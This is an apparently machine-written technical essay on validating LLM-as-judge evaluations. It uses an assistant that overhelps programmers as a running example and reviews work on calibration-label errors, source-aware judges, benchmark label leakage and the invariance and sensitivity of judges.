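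Suppose the author collects trusted labels for 100 overhelping replies and 100 acceptable ones from each of Systems A and B. Even with unlimited test data, the corrected gap of 5 points would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. She would need about 740 labels of each kind for each system to reduce it to 2.5 points. When overhelping is fairly rare, she should collect more labels for acceptable replies than for overhelping ones, because uncertainty about specificity then adds more to the standard error than uncertainty about sensitivity does.

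This expense leads researchers to borrow error rates from other settings. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measures a judge's errors on pairs of comments that include AI reviews and applies them to pairs written only by humans. This assumes the judge's error rates are the same for both, which the paper calls plausible but untested. Borrowing is safe if the settings differ only in the true share of positive cases. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment in which the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed nearly unbiased when this share differed between the calibration sample and the test. But if acceptable replies in the new setting lie closer to the threshold, specificity changes and the old error rates no longer apply.

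### Limiting the error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents constrained maximum likelihood as a method for getting more information from a small calibration sample. It uses two sets of outputs from the same system, a small one with both human and judge labels and a much larger one with only judge labels. For the coding assistant, the method would estimate the true rate of overhelping together with the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate (1 − specificity), by finding the values that make the counts in both sets most probable. The small set provides evidence about all three, while the large set shows only how often the judge flags a reply.

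With few human labels, the best fit may include implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict sensitivity and the false-positive rate to ranges calculated from those labels. They start by treating every value as equally likely, update on the human-labelled cases, and keep the central 75% of the resulting distribution. For example, if the judge flagged 16 of 20 overhelping replies, its sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.67 and 0.87. If it flagged 160 of 200, the range would narrow to roughly 0.76 to 0.83.

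Shen and colleagues tested the method by estimating a classifier's error rate on toxic comments and the rate of unsafe model answers on a safety dataset. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods without the limits. A version that groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

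These are useful but modest improvements. Mean squared error squares each miss, so cutting it by 9% would reduce a typical error of 5 points to about 4.8, and cutting it by 30% would reduce it to about 4.2. Neither would be enough to tell which of two systems is better when their scores are a point or two apart.

The limits can also bias the result if they exclude the true error rates. This risk is worth taking when labels are few and the estimate would otherwise vary a lot. But Shen and colleagues show that if the assumed error rates are fixed at slightly wrong values, the bias remains as the data grow, so the method without limits eventually does better. At a true rate of 20%, a small mistake in the assumed false-positive rate causes four times as much bias as an equal mistake in sensitivity. Their theory covers only fixed values, but the experiments suggest that the ranges they use in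 practice work well.

The method still requires calibrating each system separately, because both sets must come from the system being evaluated. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

### When the calibration labels are wrong

Every method here treats the calibration labels as correct. Lee and colleagues define the true label as the human one, and Shen and colleagues call the human labeller an oracle. That assumption is reasonable when a careful person can see the answer, but outside annotators can't see what a user wanted.

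In the earlier example, 1,000 users each received the finished file. The true rate of overhelping was 62%, because 200 users asked for a hint and another 420 wanted one but pasted only the error message. If the annotators assume that everyone who pastes a bare error message wants the finished file, they label only the replies to the 200 users who asked for a hint as overhelping. If the judge's labels follow the same assumption, they match the annotators' labels on every reply and give a rate of 20%. The calibration sample then shows a sensitivity and specificity of 1, so the correction leaves the rate at 20%.

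The correction gives the wrong result even if the judge is right. Suppose the judge has access to what each user wanted and correctly flags 62% of replies. Measured against the annotators' labels, its sensitivity is 1, but its specificity is 380 / 800 = 0.475, because it flags 420 of the 800 replies they accepted. The correction then changes the correct 62% to (0.62 + 0.475 − 1) / 0.475 = 20%, which is the annotators' incorrect figure.

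No correction works if the calibration labels misstate demand in the same way as the labels being corrected, because the error then can't be detected from the data. More labels from the same annotators would only make the wrong rate more precise, and constrained maximum likelihood would set tighter limits around incorrect error rates. The author needs calibration labels from a better source, such as a few hundred users who state how much help they want before they see the reply. Self-reports have their own errors, but they can show that people who paste the same message want different things.

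## What a semantic judge can and cannot repair

A few hundred self-reports can calibrate a set of labels, but the other replies still need labels, usually from a semantic judge. To set one up, an author decides what the judge receives, which rubric it applies, what form its verdict takes, and how to combine several verdicts into one label.

### How a judge produces a label

For the coding assistant, the judge receives at least the user's message and the reply. The author can add earlier conversations, a description of the user, an example of a good reply, or the demand d itself.

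The rubric is the set of written instructions that defines the labels. If its only question is whether the assistant helped too much, the judge has to decide what "too much" means. A better rubric describes the four levels of help and has the judge pick the one the reply reaches.

The verdict can be a label, a score or a list of faults. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, authors often combine several verdicts. Suppose a judge flags 70% of overhelping replies and 10% of acceptable ones, and its errors are independent across verdicts.

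| How the author combines the votes | Overhelping replies flagged | Acceptable replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 70% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 78% | 3% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 27% |

Flagging a reply when any single vote flags it catches nearly all unacceptable replies but wrongly flags many more acceptable ones. In practice, three votes from one model are far from independent, and combining votes doesn't remove a mistake they share, as is also true with human annotators.

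### Three judges for the error message

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which might flag any reply containing a code block as long as the user's file. This rule wrongly flags a reply that only gives a hint by quoting the whole file with a comment beside the suspicious line. It also misses a complete rewrite split into short pieces.

A judge that reads the exchange can correct both errors, because it can tell what purpose the code serves in the reply. It can also recognise a request for a hint in any wording. So it can usually estimate s well, and can estimate d when the user mentions it. When the user pastes only the error message, the judge has to guess d.

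A judge that also has the value of d can estimate s and apply the rule for overhelping without guessing. But it takes d as given, so an error in d becomes an error in the verdict.

The earlier example of 1,000 users who all received the finished file shows the difference. 400 users said how much help they wanted. The other 600 pasted only the error message, and 70% of those 600 wanted a hint. The example assumes that each judge makes only the mistakes that its inputs make unavoidable.

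| Judge | Correct labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule that flags every finished file | 620 |
| Judge that reads the exchange | 820 |
| Judge that also has the true demand | 1,000 |
| Judge that also has a demand from mistaken annotators | 580 |

Some annotators mistakenly assumed that all 600 wanted the file, and their values make the judge less accurate than it was when it had to guess. The judge in ODU-Bench scores answers against a supplied list of key points, so it likewise depends on that list being right.

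It may be better not to give the judge d, even when the author knows it. A judge told that the user wanted a hint might rate the help level of an ordinary explanation too high because it exceeds what the user wanted. The author can instead ask the judge only for s and have a program subtract d. She can then tell whether a wrong label came from an error in s or in d, and she can recompute the labels if she later corrects a value of d. If she gives the judge d, she should test that the verdict changes when d changes.

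### The same judges with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much a judge misses without the material its verdict depends on. In one of their examples, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs, understandably, since the answer was cautious and contained no guess. But one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and the same judge flagged the answer once it had the passages.

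The experiments used seven public datasets.

| Dataset | Task | What the blind judge lacked |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Checking claims against documents | The document |
| RAGTruth | Answering and summarising from supplied text | The supplied text |
| FRANK | Summarising news | The article |
| HaluEval | Question answering, dialogue and summaries | The supporting knowledge |
| WMT-MQM | Translation | The original sentence |
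| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | The instruction |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | The problem |

In each comparison, the blind and informed judges used the same model and rubric, but only the informed judge received the missing material.

The LLM-AggreFact results are the easiest to interpret, because people had already labelled each of the 1,100 claims as supported or unsupported. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but without the document all three judges scored within 0.022 of each other. Providing the document therefore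 improved scores far more than using a better model did. Another judge might still do better without the document, since three models are a small sample and a model can sometimes recognise a false claim from general knowledge.

A judge given the source can still fail to use it well. With the source, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on its summaries of long documents. On translations from English into German and Russian, the informed judge's error detection rate was 7 to 11 percentage points lower than the blind judge's.

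The size of the gain can also depend on the scoring. On RAGTruth the judges described errors in their own words, so their complaints had to be matched to the errors that annotators had marked. When a small language model did the matching, the judge found 91% of the errors with the source and 65% without it. Under a stricter method based on overlap with quoted text, the judge found 92% with the source and 95% without it, so the gain disappeared. Kumar and colleagues explain that, without the source, the judge quotes so much of the answer that it overlaps with the errors without identifying them. This is plausible, but no person checked the matches, so the LLM-AggreFact result is better evidence.

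### Why a correct reference can mislead

Many benchmarks have a reference answer for each item. Kumar and colleagues used FRANK to test whether such an answer is a good substitute for the source. Each news article in FRANK comes with a summary written by a person, and the judge had to find the incorrect sentences in other summaries of the same article.

| What the judge received besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
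|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge the reference summary alone did not help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. This is probably because good summaries of the same article can mention different facts. If a summary correctly says that a storm closed two schools and the reference leaves this out, the judge finds no support for the sentence and flags it. The article would show that the sentence is correct, but the judge seems to rely on the reference when it has both, perhaps because two short texts are easier to compare.

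The reference answer helped the judge on HaluEval, where each question has one correct answer and an answer that disagrees with the reference is usually wrong. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 without the reference or the supporting knowledge, 0.852 with the knowledge alone and 0.919 with the reference alone. Adding the reference to the knowledge raised the score by about 0.05. The 0.919 is somewhat inflated, since correct answers often repeat the reference almost word for word and are easy to accept. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the knowledge (85%).

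Helping a user is more like the summaries than the questions, because there are many good hints for user A's error. A judge given one sample hint might reject the others. It is safer to give the judge the demand and a description of each help level than to give it a sample reply.

Irrelevant material did a different kind of harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge another item's source in place of each RAGTruth answer's own, wrong accusations rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge also found more of the real errors, mainly because it flagged more text. With the true source, it made 7.5 wrong accusations per error-free answer and found even more of the real errors.

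Showing the judge only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source text, kept 98% of the recall, though it led to slightly more wrong accusations. By analogy, one earlier message in which A says that she is learning to program might help a judge as much as her whole chat history would. That message, if it exists, is difficult to find.

On HaluEval's questions, a blind judge, which lacked the relevant fact, wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it received both question and answer, and 20% when it received only the answer. The prompts differed in other ways too, but Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and flag answers that differed from it. Similarly, a judge that has to guess d could easily rely on its own idea of what programmers want.

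### When a system acts on the verdict

In the cases discussed so far, a wrong verdict only produced a wrong label. Developers also feed verdicts back to a system so it can revise its work, and a wrong verdict can then damage that work. Kumar and colleagues tested one round of revision on IFEval, GSM8K and HaluEval. A program scored the revisions on the first two. On HaluEval, a program looked for the known answer, and a small language model checked replies that worded it differently.

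| Feedback to the system | IFEval constraints passed | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Correct verdict from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's report led the system to fix 90 constraints and break 331, while the bare request to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. A judge that isn't told the user asked for lowercase letters may well mark missing capitals as an error, and a system that corrects them will break a constraint it had met. In a smaller run with three rounds of feedback, the share of constraints passed fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

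The blind judge in this experiment had neither the user's request nor the constraints, which is an unusually severe handicap. In another test, the judge received the request without its requirements on format, length and wording, as if these were in a separate system prompt. Its feedback still lowered the pass rate by 8 points.

The results on the other two datasets, HaluEval and GSM8K, are less clear. The blind judge's feedback lowered scores on both, but a bare request to revise lowered them nearly as much on HaluEval and far more on GSM8K. The system probably had nothing to check its arithmetic against and changed correct answers because it was asked to revise. The informed judge's small advantage over the bare request on IFEval could be due to chance, and its feedback slightly lowered the GSM8K score. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, blind feedback again lowered all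 three scores, while informed feedback raised all three.

For the coding assistant, the effect would depend on how accurately the judge estimates what users want. If the judge's feedback leads the assistant to give all 600 users who pasted only the error message a hint instead of the finished file, the 420 who wanted a hint benefit and the 180 who wanted the file lose it. If only 40% wanted a hint, the same feedback would help 240 users and harm 360.

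### How far these results apply to a user's wishes

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the numerical bar set in advance, though 50 went in the predicted direction. Every attempt to predict results for individual items from information-theoretic quantities failed. Predictions about the main contrasts did better. For example, every blind judge scored at most 0.65 on LLM-AggreFact and every informed judge at least 0.75, as predicted. The results therefore give weak support to the theory behind the study but fairly strong support to the finding that judges need the relevant material. Readers can't verify when the predictions were made, because the researchers, who all work at the company Hosho, kept them in a private repository.

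For user demand, a more important limitation is that the missing material was sources and instructions, which were already written down and only had to be copied into the judge's prompt. If user A never expressed a wish, there is no text to copy. The experiments are a good reason to supply the demand when the author has reliable evidence of it, but they don't help her get that evidence.

They also provide little evidence about the effect of a wrong demand. The wrong documents came from other items, so a careful judge could have noticed that they were off topic. A judge that receives d = 4 for user A has no such clue, because some people who send that message do want the finished file.

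### Writing down what a searcher wants

Researchers who evaluate search engines have long dealt with a similar problem. A reader can't tell from a query such as "jaguar speed" whether the searcher means the animal or the car, or which pages would be useful. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations that began in 1992, therefore gives its human assessors a written topic with three parts. The title resembles a query, the description explains what the searcher wants, and the narrative often specifies which documents count as relevant.

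Language models that judge relevance often receive only the query. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, tested whether having a model write the missing description and narrative helps. They used two collections of Bing queries, which had no written topics, and Robust04, an older collection with human-written topics. The table gives Cohen's kappa between human labels and those of their main judge, gpt-oss-120b.

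| What the judge received | Bing queries, 2019 | Bing queries, 2020 | Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query or topic | 0.41 (query) | 0.39 (query) | 0.56 (human-written topic) |
| Topic that a model wrote from the query | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Topic that a model wrote from the query, one relevant document and one irrelevant one | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

When the model had only the query, the topic it wrote made little difference on the 2020 queries and lowered agreement on the 2019 ones. The data-processing inequality would lead us to expect this, since a longer version of the query contains no new evidence about the searcher. The improvement came from the two documents, which showed what human assessors had counted as relevant. On Robust04, this judge's agreement was always lower with model-written topics than with human-written ones.

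Written topics also made four model judges more consistent with each other. Their agreement, measured by multi-rater kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on the 2019 queries and from 0.43 to 0.49 on the 2020 queries. The share of documents they labeled relevant fell from 71% with the query alone to 60% with the full topic for 2019, and from 63% to 51% for 2020. Human assessors had labeled only 44% and 32% relevant, so much of the bias remained.

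None of this shows that the topics describe what the original searchers wanted. Nobody asked the people who typed the Bing queries, and the human labels came from assessors who had to interpret the queries. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that a topic can lead to the right relevance labels without revealing what the searcher needed. The same person wrote each of the newest Robust04 topics and judged its documents, so those labels are closer to first-party labels.

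An author could adapt the TREC format to the coding assistant by asking users to write a short note before they see the reply. User A might write that she wants to understand the error, and that a good reply points to the right line without correcting it. The judge would then know that d = 1. If a language model wrote the note from the bare error message instead, the note would be a guess. Judges who read the same note would probably agree with one another more, even if the guess was wrong.

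### Borrowing judgments about similar replies

Another way to supply missing context is to show the judge how people assessed other replies to the same prompt. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that write messages on a user's behalf. In one scenario, the agent has to ask a foundation for a $12,500 grant on behalf of an organisation. GPT-5.5 wrote the request but also disclosed the organisation's bank balance. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people in that situation expect, which the judge can't tell from the message alone.

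The dataset contains 1,350 scenarios, each with two responses. The 599 annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, and explained why. When a judge scores a new response to one of these scenarios, it can read the two earlier responses and the annotators' comments on them.

Tamber and colleagues had four judges score new responses from 12 model runs. The comments improved agreement between every pair of judges, raising the average kappa from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions.

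The judges could have agreed more because they adopted the same mistakes, so the researchers also tested their accuracy against 60 responses that the researchers had carefully labelled themselves. When a judge saw comments on the other response in the scenario, its average kappa with these labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 for omissions. Kappa rose further, to 0.59 and 0.47, when the judge also saw the annotators' labels for the response it was scoring, but this comparison is less informative because a judge could copy those labels.

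These gains in accuracy are much smaller than the gains in agreement between judges. The samples differ, and 60 responses are too few for precise estimates, but the gap suggests that some of the added agreement comes from judges following the same comments rather than from better judgment. For omissions, two of the four judges agreed slightly less with the researchers when they had comments on the other response.

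The comments also helped with training. Tamber and colleagues trained a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, using a judge with access to them, and the share of its responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. Training with a reward model that was trained on the same dataset, but not given the comments on each scenario, raised the share only to 26.1%. The judges used to measure the improvement also relied on annotators' comments, so the responses improved by these annotators' standards.

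Those standards have several biases. The annotators were all fluent English speakers recruited through one online platform, and people elsewhere may have different expectations about privacy. Language models invented the scenarios, and the researchers kept only pairs of responses in which three models agreed that at least one leaked, so cases that models overlook are missing. Annotators didn't see the records the agent had consulted, and they noticed omissions mostly when the other response contained the missing fact.

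Annotators are outside observers, but this is less of a problem for privacy than for demand. Whether a disclosure violates a social norm depends partly on what people in general think, so annotators' opinions are direct evidence. But what user A wanted doesn't depend on others' opinions, so mistaken comments about it would mislead every judge that reads them. Even for privacy, Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can't match any particular user's preferences.

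### Checking a record instead

Sometimes the missing fact is in a log, and a program can look it up. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) proposes using such a program instead of a model judge when an agent answers questions from a company's records. The program checks what the agent searched for, what it opened, whether it was allowed to open it, and whether the evidence existed at the relevant time. Suppose the question is whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a customer might leave. If the agent says yes because of a report dated 12 March, it has used evidence the employee couldn't have had, and a judge that reads only the answer can't detect this.

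In Flynt's main example, an agent was asked whether anyone had created a certain page on a given day. The agent said no without ever opening the page, which did exist. Two model judges gave the response 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the search 0.273. For questions of this kind, the answer counts for 30% and the search for 70%, so the combined score was 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

This is a good example of a blind judge accepting a fluent mistake, but it is not a fair comparison of judges and programs, because the judges had only the question and the response, while the program had the log and the correct answer. Since the answer was false, an answer key would have caught it too. Checking the search is more valuable when the answer happens to be right, for example when an agent correctly says that no page exists but never looked for one.

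The strongest argument for a program is that it gives the same score every time it processes the same log, so if a score changes after a software update, the agent's behaviour must have changed. A program also can't be persuaded by confident prose. When an explicit rule and a complete record are enough to determine the answer, there is little reason to use a model to estimate it.

GroundEval still depends on a person to specify what it should check. It drafts the rules from an observed run of the agent, but a person has to review them and add anything the run did not involve. It also needs software to connect it to the agent, and it misses evidence that the agent used without leaving a log entry. Flynt tested it with one model on 96 questions about one simulated company, so it is unclear how well it would work on a real company's less orderly records.

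Some of GroundEval's questions have answers that a log cannot contain. One is whether a message to an outside contact would have been written if nobody had first opened an incident report. The log records that both events happened and that an identifier links them, but not what would have happened otherwise. The configuration file defines this kind of link as causal. That is acceptable in a simulation, where the designer decides what causes what, but in a real company it would be an assumption.

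For the coding assistant, different parts of the problem call for different methods.

| Question | Evidence that could settle it | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant change the file? | The file before and after | Program |
| Did it have permission to open the file? | Access rights and the log | Program |
| Did it explain the fault or only correct it? | The reply | Semantic judge |
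| Did the user ask for a hint? | The conversation | Semantic judge |
| How much help did a user who sent only the error message want? | Nothing in the log or the conversation | Asking the user |

Other quantities that leave no reliable record include whether the user was satisfied, whether she welcomed an interruption, and whether she would have accepted an offer the assistant never made. Flynt deliberately excludes style and subjective quality from GroundEval's scope.

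Some records approximate these quantities. A program can easily check a "hints only" setting, for instance, but the setting describes what the user usually wants, which may differ from what she wants in a message sent an hour before a deadline. Her later actions can also mislead. If she deletes the finished file, she may have wanted only a hint, or she may have found a bug in it. An author who uses deletions as evidence of overhelping should first ask a sample of users why they deleted their files.

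## Why agreement with the labels does not validate a judge

A semantic judge can match a benchmark's labels without working out what any user wanted. Authors usually check their judge against these labels, but a match on 90% of items, for example, does not show that the judge can tell when an assistant gives too much help.

### When the script leaves a clue

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 scripted users, of whom half want a hint (d = 1) and half want the finished file (d = 4). The assistant gives everyone the finished file, so the correct label is "overhelps" for the first half. The language model that wrote the messages happened to make the requests for hints shorter, with 90% of them under 30 words, compared with 10% of the others. A rule that flags the reply whenever the message is under 30 words will match 90% of the labels.

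*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the makers of ODU-Bench) calls a label provenance-inherited if it follows from the condition that generated the item, rather than from a reading by someone who doesn't know that condition. In the example, the condition is the value of d in the script. Every label may be correct, but d also affected the length of the message. If real users who want hints write messages as long as anyone else's, the 30-word rule will be right only about half the time.

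A benchmark whose labels depend on a hidden quantity, such as demand, can fail in two opposite ways. If the text reveals too little about demand, even a perfect reader scores badly. If the generator leaves a clue to the label that has nothing to do with demand, a judge that ignores demand scores well.

The same benchmark can have both faults. Suppose every message contains only an error log, and the logs for users who want hints are shorter. Nobody could tell from a real log what the user wanted, yet the accuracy ceiling on this benchmark is at least 0.9, because the ceiling depends on anything in the text that predicts the label. A high ceiling is a good sign only if the author has ruled out clues like log length.

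### Validation power

Chen and colleagues propose measuring how much room a set of labels leaves for a judge to do better than a predictor that reads only surface form. They call this validation power:

VP = a_hum − a_imp.

Here a_hum is the agreement that people can reach with the labels, and a_imp is the best agreement that any of a few deliberately simple predictors can reach. Both are corrected for chance, as kappa is. One predictor uses only the length of a response, another uses counts of features such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and another uses short character sequences. None of them receives the evidence a person would need to work out the right label.

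The table applies the formula to four invented versions of the benchmark. Half of the labels are "overhelps", so kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1.

| What the messages contain | People's accuracy | Best surface predictor | Validation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear request, with no difference in length | 90% | 55% | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| A clear request, shorter for hints | 90% | 90% | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
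| Only an error log, with no difference in length | 50% | 50% | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Only an error log, shorter for hints | 50% | 90% | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |

In the first version, a judge that matches 88% of the labels has probably understood the requests. In the second, it may have understood them or used their length, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. In the last, it must have found the clue, because there was nothing to understand.

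Validation power also depends on the input mode, the form in which the judge sees each item. In per-item mode, the judge sees one response and labels it. In paired mode, it sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses between them. If the better response is always the shorter of the two, but typical lengths differ greatly from prompt to prompt, length will predict the label poorly in per-item mode but perfectly in paired mode. Conversely, in the scripted example, the length of the user's message reveals the label of a single exchange, but a judge can't use that length alone to choose between two replies to the message. The author should therefore measure validation power in the mode in which she will use the judge.

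Chen and colleagues ran their simple predictors on five public sets used to test judges and reward models. In per-item mode the sets looked fairly sound, with kappas between 0.07 and 0.30. The paired results cover only four of the sets, because HelpSteer2 has ratings of single responses. The last row is a corpus of scientific claims that some of the same researchers had built, in which each label follows directly from how the item was generated.

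| Label set | Where the labels come from | Pairs | Accuracy from surface form alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| Scientific claims | Role in the pair | 5,078 | 99.6% |

Guessing would score 50%. The public sets are far from the extreme case in the last row, but a score of 65% on most of them is still very little evidence that a judge is valid.

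RewardBench tried to stop length from giving the answer away by keeping preferred responses no longer than rejected ones. In the released set, choosing the shorter response is right for 59.7% of pairs, so the control seems to have replaced one length clue with another. RM-Bench does better, probably because it includes the responses in each pair at three levels of style. The scripted benchmark could do the same by including short, medium and long versions of every request, for both hints and finished files.

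MT-Bench does not fit the theory well. Its labels are people's votes, which should be harder to predict from surface form than labels from a generator, yet they were the easiest of the four to predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that either their definition of provenance-inherited labels is incomplete or people's preferences on this task are largely about length, and they say they can't tell which.

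They also did not estimate how well people agree with any of these label sets, so they report a_imp but not validation power. If independent readers matched 80% of MT-Bench's votes, its validation power would be about 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25, which leaves some room for a good judge to stand out. If readers matched only 67%, there would be no room.

### Clues and gaps in labels from real records

Labels from real events can have the same problem. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 42 tasks in which a model predicts how people received a text, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or readers upvoted a joke. Before interpreting the scores, they looked for clues unrelated to the text's merits. They found they could recover one label, for friction in the review of contributions to a library of computer-checked mathematics,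 from metadata about the same review.

Another task was to tell *Saturday Night Live* sketches that aired from those the producers cut after the dress rehearsal. On a version with fan transcripts, a simple predictor using short sequences of characters scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.55 when the researchers transcribed both groups with the same speech recognition system, so it had apparently been detecting differences between transcribers. A benchmark author would create the same clue by using one language model to write the users who want hints and another to write the rest.

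Differences between groups can also inflate a score. Spangher and colleagues used AUC to measure how well models predicted whether agencies responded to public comments on proposed regulations. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Adding the agency's identity to a model's input raised its AUC from 0.796 to 0.827, higher than that of a model trained on the full text (0.817). But the agencies' response rates ranged from 39% to 89%, so the agency's identity helped predict a response regardless of what the comment said. Within agencies, adding this information left the AUC almost unchanged (0.772 without it and 0.768 with it).

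If half of a benchmark's conversations come from a programming course and half from a workplace, a judge of demand could easily do well by recognising course exercises and assuming that students want hints, without identifying any student who wants the finished file. The author should therefore also report agreement separately for the course and workplace conversations.

Some of these checks are easy to automate. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built from public records of loan defaults, runs them whenever its contents change. Among other things, it checks for a single numeric column that nearly separates the two labels, a relationship between the label and an item's position in the file, and columns that identify individual rows. The audit admitted 19 datasets and rejected seven, three of them because a feature revealed the label or a rule had generated the label. An equivalent audit for a demand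 benchmark would test whether message length, file order, number of turns or the name of the generating model predicts d.

Labels inferred from what people happened to mention have a different fault. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) audited such labels in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* and warn that a criterion should not count as a negative just because it went unmentioned. They found their judge to be right in most cases where it conflicted with the label. That result needs some caution, because the arbiter in their label checks was sensitive to wording. Adding a definition to a concept's name flipped 46% of the arbiter's verdicts.

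On a demand benchmark, this effect could lead the author to choose a useless judge over a perfect one. In the earlier group of 1,000 users who all received the finished file, 620 wanted only a hint. Suppose one in ten of the 620 complained, and the author labels a reply "overhelps" only if the user complained. She then has 62 positive labels. A judge that correctly flags all 620 replies matches 442 of the 1,000 labels, while a judge that never flags anything matches 938. Correcting for known error rates wouldn't help unless she first found out what the users who didn't complain had wanted.

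### Invariance and sensitivity

Even with sound labels, an agreement score doesn't show what would make the judge change its mind. Chen and colleagues test this by editing the item. Some edits leave the correct verdict as it was, for example by changing only the formatting. Other edits are just as small but reverse the correct verdict. They define

S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it,

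R = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should change it.

S is invariance and R is sensitivity. A good judge scores high on both. A judge that always answers "overhelps" has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R would be 0.5 for both of these useless judges, so Chen and colleagues report the two values separately.

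They also prove that neither value limits the other. The two probabilities come from different edits, so one can construct a judge that keeps its verdict on any chosen share of the harmless edits and changes it on any chosen share of the others. For instance, a judge with S = 0.95 could have R = 0.95 or R = 0.05. So years of research showing that judges resist changes in formatting or word order can't establish that they notice changes in meaning.

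The proof shows only what is possible. In practice, when a judge gives scores, moving the cut-off between verdicts usually raises either S or R and lowers the other. For example, if almost no item reaches the cut-off, edits hardly ever change the verdict. Comparing two judges' R values is therefore fair only if their S values are similar.

### What seven judges noticed

The experiment, published in August 2026, was about overclaiming in science, not user demand. The judges graded how closely sentences kept to the evidence. If the evidence supports "the method may improve performance in this basin", a scope edit extends the claim to more cases, such as all basins. A strength edit makes the claim more confident about the same cases, for example by replacing "may improve" with "substantially improves".

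One language model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them, but people decided whether an edit had changed the correct verdict. Three annotators read each of 478 pairs in random order, without knowing which sentence had been edited or what type of edit it was, and said which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. On average, two annotators agreed 85% of the time. The researchers kept 246 edits that a majority confirmed as overclaiming and 96 confirmed as harmless. They had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which agreement was below 75%.

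They then chose a cut-off for each judge that gave an S of at least 0.90.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
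| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges changed their verdict after 32% of the edits that should have changed it and 5.5% of those that should not have. They were therefore responding to meaning to some extent, but missed about two thirds of the changes in meaning. All seven missed more changes of strength than of scope, with an average gap of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). Removing a hedge was the hardest edit to notice (R = 0.210), perhaps because nothing in the resulting sentence looks wrong.

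This is good evidence that a stable judge can be insensitive. It is weaker evidence about which judge is best, because the S values are only roughly matched. The two judges with the lowest R also have the highest S, and one of them, GLM-4.7 Flash, used its grading scale so coarsely that it left only two usable cut-offs. The judges are also mostly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may be more sensitive.

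S probably makes the judges look better than they are. The researchers planned five kinds of harmless edit, but the two that lengthened the sentence failed the agreement test, so the result doesn't cover length, one of the best-known influences on judges.

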